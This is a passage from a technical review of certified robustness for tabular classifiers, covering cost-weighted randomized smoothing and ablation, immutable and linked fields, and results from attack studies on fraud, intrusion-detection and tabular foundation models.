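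The certificate doesn't rule out attacks that use rows outside the budget. A forged payslip can show 99 weekly hours as easily as 41. Changing the clerk's hours from 40 to 99 is a shift of 4.9 standard deviations, while the largest l1 radius in the joint tests on ADULT is 1.5. An l0 budget of 1 would cover this change, but it is too small when one lie changes several fields. If the clerk claims to be married, for example, his marital status and his relationship field both change.

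The attacker's aim also affects which rows matter. Kireev and colleagues assume that a fraudster only wants a fraudulent row to pass as legitimate. The useful figure is then certified accuracy on those rows, since nobody gains by making an honest payment look like fraud.

### An l1 budget in money

Scaling each feature by the cost of changing it turns an l1 budget into a spending limit. Suppose the clerk has $100, and faking each extra weekly hour costs him $10 and each extra $1,000 of capital gain costs $5. He can add 10 hours, $20,000 of gain, or a mixture such as 5 hours and $10,000 of gain.

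The operator can choose a dollar amount L and give each feature uniform noise with a half-width of L divided by its price per unit. A shift that costs c dollars then changes the vote share by at most c/(2L), whichever features it uses. The certified budget in dollars is therefore

2L(p − 1/2).

With L = $200, a row needs a vote share above 0.75 to withstand $100 of changes. A share of 0.8 certifies $120. The next table compares this noise with ordinary noise on the standard-deviation scale, also at a threshold of 0.75.

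| | Weekly hours | Capital gain |
|---|---|---|
| Most that $100 can buy | 10 hours | $20,000 |
| Noise half-width, priced | 20 hours | $40,000 |
| Noise half-width, standard-deviation scale | 65 hours | $40,000 |

On the standard-deviation scale, covering $20,000 of gain takes an l1 radius of 2.71. The same radius covers 32.5 extra hours, which would cost $325. The operator has to add more than three times as much noise to the hours to protect against changes the clerk cannot afford.

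*Towards Strong Certified Defense with Universal Asymmetric Randomization* (Hong, Kundu and colleagues, 2025) proves the general result for uniform, Gaussian and Laplace noise. If noise with equal scales certifies a radius R, then noise multiplied by σᵢ in feature i certifies every change whose size is at most R after each δᵢ is divided by σᵢ. A plain l1 radius can understate this certificate, because the largest ordinary l1 ball inside the certified region has a radius of only R times the smallest σᵢ. For the priced noise above, that radius is 0.83 standard deviations, although the certificate covers every change within the clerk's budget. The paper reports up to 182.6% higher certified accuracy at large radii than earlier methods, but only on images.

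*Localized Randomized Smoothing for Collective Robustness Certification* (Schuchardt, Wollschläger and colleagues, 2022) uses the same weights to protect some parts of an input more than others. Adding more noise to a feature protects it more but, as usual, lowers accuracy. The main text gives the radius for uniform noise as Φ⁻¹(p), but the correct value is 2(p − 1/2). At p = 0.9 the printed formula gives 1.28 instead of 0.80, so a certificate based on it would be unsound. The experiments cover image segmentation and citation networks, where one input has many predictions and the attacker has to divide a budget among them, which gives the defender an advantage that is missing when a table row has only one label.

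### Fixed fees

The payslip costs $10 whatever income it shows, so a price per unit doesn't describe it. A fixed fee per field calls for a weighted l0 budget, and ablation can provide one. Suppose field i costs at least cᵢ dollars to change, and the noise hides it, independently of the others, with probability e^(−cᵢ/L). The probabilities multiply, so the noise hides all the altered fields with probability e^(−c/L), where c is their total price. A spending limit of B dollars therefore requires

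p > 1.5 − e^(−B/L).

With L = $50 and a limit of $10, the threshold is 0.681. The applicant's income appears in 18% of copies, the postcode in 2% and the device type in 0.2%. A field that costs ten cents to fake contributes almost nothing to the vote. Each field must be priced at its cheapest change, because changing an email address may cost 12 cents or $50 depending on the domain.

Noise that replaces values instead of hiding them can also be set per field, but the exact calculation becomes much slower as the number of noise levels grows. For binary data, Schuchardt and colleagues instead use a bound based on the mean and variance of the model's scores, which can be computed in linear time.

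### Fields the attacker cannot change

An attacker can't change an immutable field, so its price is infinite and both schemes add no noise to it. The proof still holds because the field has the same value in the original and altered rows.

Suppose the operator of an ADULT model treats age, sex, race, native country and the census weight as immutable. Every ablated copy of a record can then include these five fields, plus two chosen at random from the other nine. One changed field is visible in 2/9 of the copies, so the threshold for certifying a prediction against one change is 0.722 of the vote. Ablation over all 14 fields has a threshold of 0.714 when only three fields are visible. Fixing the five fields gives the model seven fields instead of three and raises the threshold by only 0.008. There are only 36 possible pairs, so the model can be run on all of them and the vote computed exactly.

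*Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* applies this idea to language models that classify network traffic. It adds Gaussian noise only to fields that a remote attacker sets directly, such as packet sizes and port numbers. Each dataset has 14 to 27 such fields. On one dataset, the smoothed classifier abstained on up to 68% of inputs with noise in every field, compared with 8% with noise in only the controllable fields. But the model had been trained with noise in only the controllable fields. When compared with a model trained with noise in every field, its certified accuracy on that dataset was 4 to 19 percentage points higher.

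Noise in randomly chosen sets of fields did about as well, within 2 points on average. The choice of fields therefore affects what the certificate covers more than it affects the score. A model with noise in the wrong fields can have the same certified accuracy but give no protection against the changes attackers make.

### Fields that move together

The traffic paper argues that links between fields make its certificate conservative but still sound. That is right when all the linked fields have noise, because the linked changes are then a subset of the changes within the certified radius. The argument fails when a link joins a noisy field to one without noise. The paper adds no noise to aggregates such as flow rates because the attacker controls them only indirectly. But an attacker who sends more bytes in the same time also raises the flow rate. The certificate doesn't cover the altered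 row, because it holds only if the flow rate stays fixed.

The operator can avoid this by adding noise to the raw fields and recomputing the derived ones from the noisy values. The recomputation is part of the base classifier, like a fixed rule for repairing impossible rows, so a change to the raw fields also updates the fields derived from them. This works only if the row contains everything needed for the recomputation.

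Such links are common in traffic data. Zaro (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization*, checked eight identities, such as bytes per second being total bytes divided by duration. All the clean test flows satisfied them, but after standard attacks, 74% to 93% of the altered flows broke at least one. Recomputing the derived fields after every step did not change the results much, so in this case the impossible rows had not distorted the measurements much.

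### Training against prices

Kireev and colleagues train a neural network on the most damaging changes an attacker can afford, given the price of each change. They then merge categorical values that the network treats similarly after training. Tree models trained on the merged values gain some of the network's robustness.

One of their tables, IEEECIS, has about 600,000 card transactions. They balanced the classes and gave the attacker $10:

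| Model | Accuracy, clean | Accuracy, attacked |
|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 83.6% | 48.0% |
| Random forest, merged values | 81.0% | 81.0% |
| Boosted trees (LightGBM) | 81.2% | 53.9% |
| Boosted trees, merged values | 79.3% | 78.5% |
| Stumps trained for an unweighted l1 budget | 52.4% | 11.1% |

The last row uses the training method of Wang and colleagues. Kireev and colleagues conclude that l1 training alone is not enough for tabular data. But the stumps in that row were barely better than chance on clean data, so the result is better evidence of failed training than of a problem with suitably weighted l1 budgets.

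The figures for attacked rows come from a search for affordable changes, so they are not certificates. A certificate would be easy to add for this table. The attacker can alter only the email domain, device type and card type, and a new card type costs at least $20, so a $10 budget allows changes only to the email domain and device type. Running a deterministic model on every affordable pair of those two values would determine whether any allowed change alters a row's prediction.

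### Attacks that obey the rules of the table

*Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models* shows how much the rules can matter. Its intrusion detector uses four fields: bytes sent, longest gap between packets, protocol and connection state. The detector was 99.3% accurate on clean rows. The table gives the share of predictions each attack changed.

| Attack | Ignoring the rules | Obeying the rules |
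|---|---|---|
| BoundaryAttack | 68.8% | 9.4% |
| HopSkipJumpAttack | 81.8% | 42.9% |
| A2PM, designed for tables | – | 89.2% |

When the rules were not enforced, HopSkipJumpAttack put values as high as 247,739 into one-hot columns, which can only contain 0 or 1. Ignoring the rules made both general attacks look stronger than they were, but the attack that applied the rules from the start was still the most effective.

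The typical distance for A2PM was 2.05, on a measure where one changed category counts as 2, so the attack typically changed one category and shifted the numerical features slightly. Where such an attack succeeds, no sound joint certificate can cover one changed category together with a numerical shift of that size. The paper's limit for a realistic change, about 4, is generous because it allows both categorical fields to change at once.

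Yadav, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines*, tested models that classify a row by its similarity to training rows. On tables they used an attack that first looks for a damaging change and then adjusts the row to satisfy rules found in the data. With a limit of 0.01 on the change in each feature, accuracy before and after the full attack was:

| Model | Phishing | Bank marketing | ADULT |
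|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 94.8% → 42.0% | 87.8% → 84.3% | 84.3% → 64.2% |
| Kernel ridge regression | 92.6% → 31.1% | 89.7% → 85.7% | 72.4% → 51.2% |
| Recursive feature machine | 95.2% → 63.5% | 89.7% → 75.0% | 80.8% → 38.0% |

Yadav and colleagues conclude that kernel machines are more robust than the neural network on the first two tables and less robust on ADULT. But at this budget, only one of the two kernel models beats the network on each of those two tables. The accuracies after the attack include only rows that satisfy the rules, so each may cover a different set of rows. At a larger budget, kernel ridge regression was 91.9% accurate on the bank table after the first stage of the attack, higher than on clean data.

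### Intrusion detectors checked by exact search

Zaro's study comes closest to a certificate for a realistic attacker. Its attacker can alter 42 of 82 traffic features, mostly the size and timing of packets from the attacker's own computer. An l∞ budget limits the change in each feature, measured in standard deviations on a logarithmic scale. A budget of 0.2 lets the attacker roughly double a typical feature, and a budget of 0.5 lets the attacker multiply it by about five.

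For the two tree ensembles, Zaro used the integer program of Kantchelian and colleagues, with constraints that kept whole-number features as whole numbers and each minimum below the corresponding mean and maximum. A flow counts as certified if the program proves that no allowed change gets it past the detector. The test covered up to 200 flows from each attack family in each of five runs. In the first two columns of the table, the figures for the trees are certified detection rates, and those for the neural networks are detection rates under the strongest attack tried. The last column is for attack families missing from the training data.

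| Detector | Budget 0.2 | Budget 0.5 | Unseen families |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | at least 99.8% | at least 98.8% | 76.2% |
| XGBoost (boosted trees) | at least 100.0%, rounded | at least 99.3% | 40.2% |
| Convolutional network | 90.9% | 18.7% | 25.8% |
| FT-Transformer | 94.6% | 66.7% | 22.8% |

The trees may be robust because they rely on fields the attacker cannot change. Zaro suggests, but has not tested, that many tree splits use the victim's responses and protocol flags. The random train-test split also helps every detector, because flows from one attack session can be in both sets.

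XGBoost detects only 40.2% of attacks from unseen families, although its certificates for known families are nearly perfect. A new kind of attack may not resemble any certified row, so it can fall outside every certified region.

### Tabular foundation models

A tabular foundation model is a large network trained in advance, usually on synthetic tables. Given labelled example rows, called the context, it classifies a new row without further training. *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models* (Djilani, Simonetto and colleagues, 2025) tests attacks on two such models, TabPFNv2 and TabICL. The attacker knows the model and its context but can change only the row being classified, by a distance of at most 0.5 and within each table's rules. The figures are the share of positive-class rows that the model classified correctly before and after the attack.

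| Model | Credit (LCLD) | Phishing links (URL) | Intensive care (WIDS) |
|---|---|---|---|
| TabPFNv2 | 59.7% → 9.0% | 97.1% → 25.2% | 70.7% → 30.8% |
| TabICL | 59.6% → 10.2% | 96.7% → 20.2% | 75.5% → 30.5% |
| XGBoost | 67.9% → 10.3% | 97.4% → 16.3% | 80.4% → 35.7% |
| STG, a neural network | 66.0% → 52.6% | 93.3% → 56.9% | 77.6% → 63.6% |

The foundation models are about as fragile as XGBoost and much more fragile than STG. The intensive-care table is a weaker test of security because it is unclear who would falsify a patient's record to change a survival prediction. Kireev and colleagues make the same objection to using breast cancer data.

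Djilani and colleagues also replaced context rows with attacked versions, without changing the model's weights. This raised accuracy under attack on the credit table from 9.9% to as much as 41.2%, compared with 81.5% for STG after adversarial training.

### Do any of these models have an l0 or l1 certificate?

None of the four attack studies reports an l0 or l1 certificate, but Zaro's exact results imply an l1 certificate. If the shifts add up to at most 0.5, no single shift exceeds 0.5, so the change is within the l∞ budget that the program searched. At least 98.8% of the random forest's test flows therefore have a certified l1 radius of 0.5 over the 42 features, for rows that obey the program's rules. The results don't imply an l0 certificate, because an l0 budget doesn't limit the size of a change.

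Yadav and colleagues consider certification difficult for kernel machines because the boundary between classes is not convex. A simple bound does exist. For a Gaussian kernel K, a standard inequality limits the change in the model's score between rows x and x′ to

‖f‖ × √(2 − 2K(x, x′)),

where ‖f‖ is a norm that the program can compute from the training rows and their weights. K depends only on the l2 distance, so the bound gives an l2 certificate, and therefore an l1 certificate, without sampling. It is probably loose for models that fit their training data closely, since their norms tend to be large.

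No l0 or l1 certificate for tabular foundation models appears to have been published by early December 2026. Other work on their robustness is empirical. *Noise Immunity in In-Context Tabular Learning* (2026) found that TabPFN's performance held up when the data had irrelevant columns and wrong labels, but neither is a deliberate attack on a row. *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) distorted the data in eight ways. TabPFNv2 and TabICLv2 were at least as accurate as a tuned XGBoost model under seven of the eight distortions.

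The integer program scales poorly to tables with many features and mixed constraints, as Baviskar writes that certified methods often do, but smoothing does not. Foundation models could suit ablation particularly well. For each of ADULT's 364 subsets of three features, the operator could remove the other columns from both the context and the row. Each subset would have its own predictor without training, which would avoid the weakness of the single linear model in Hammoudeh and Lowd's ablation tests. The 364 predictions would give an exact vote and an l0 certificate if the model is deterministic and the context is clean.
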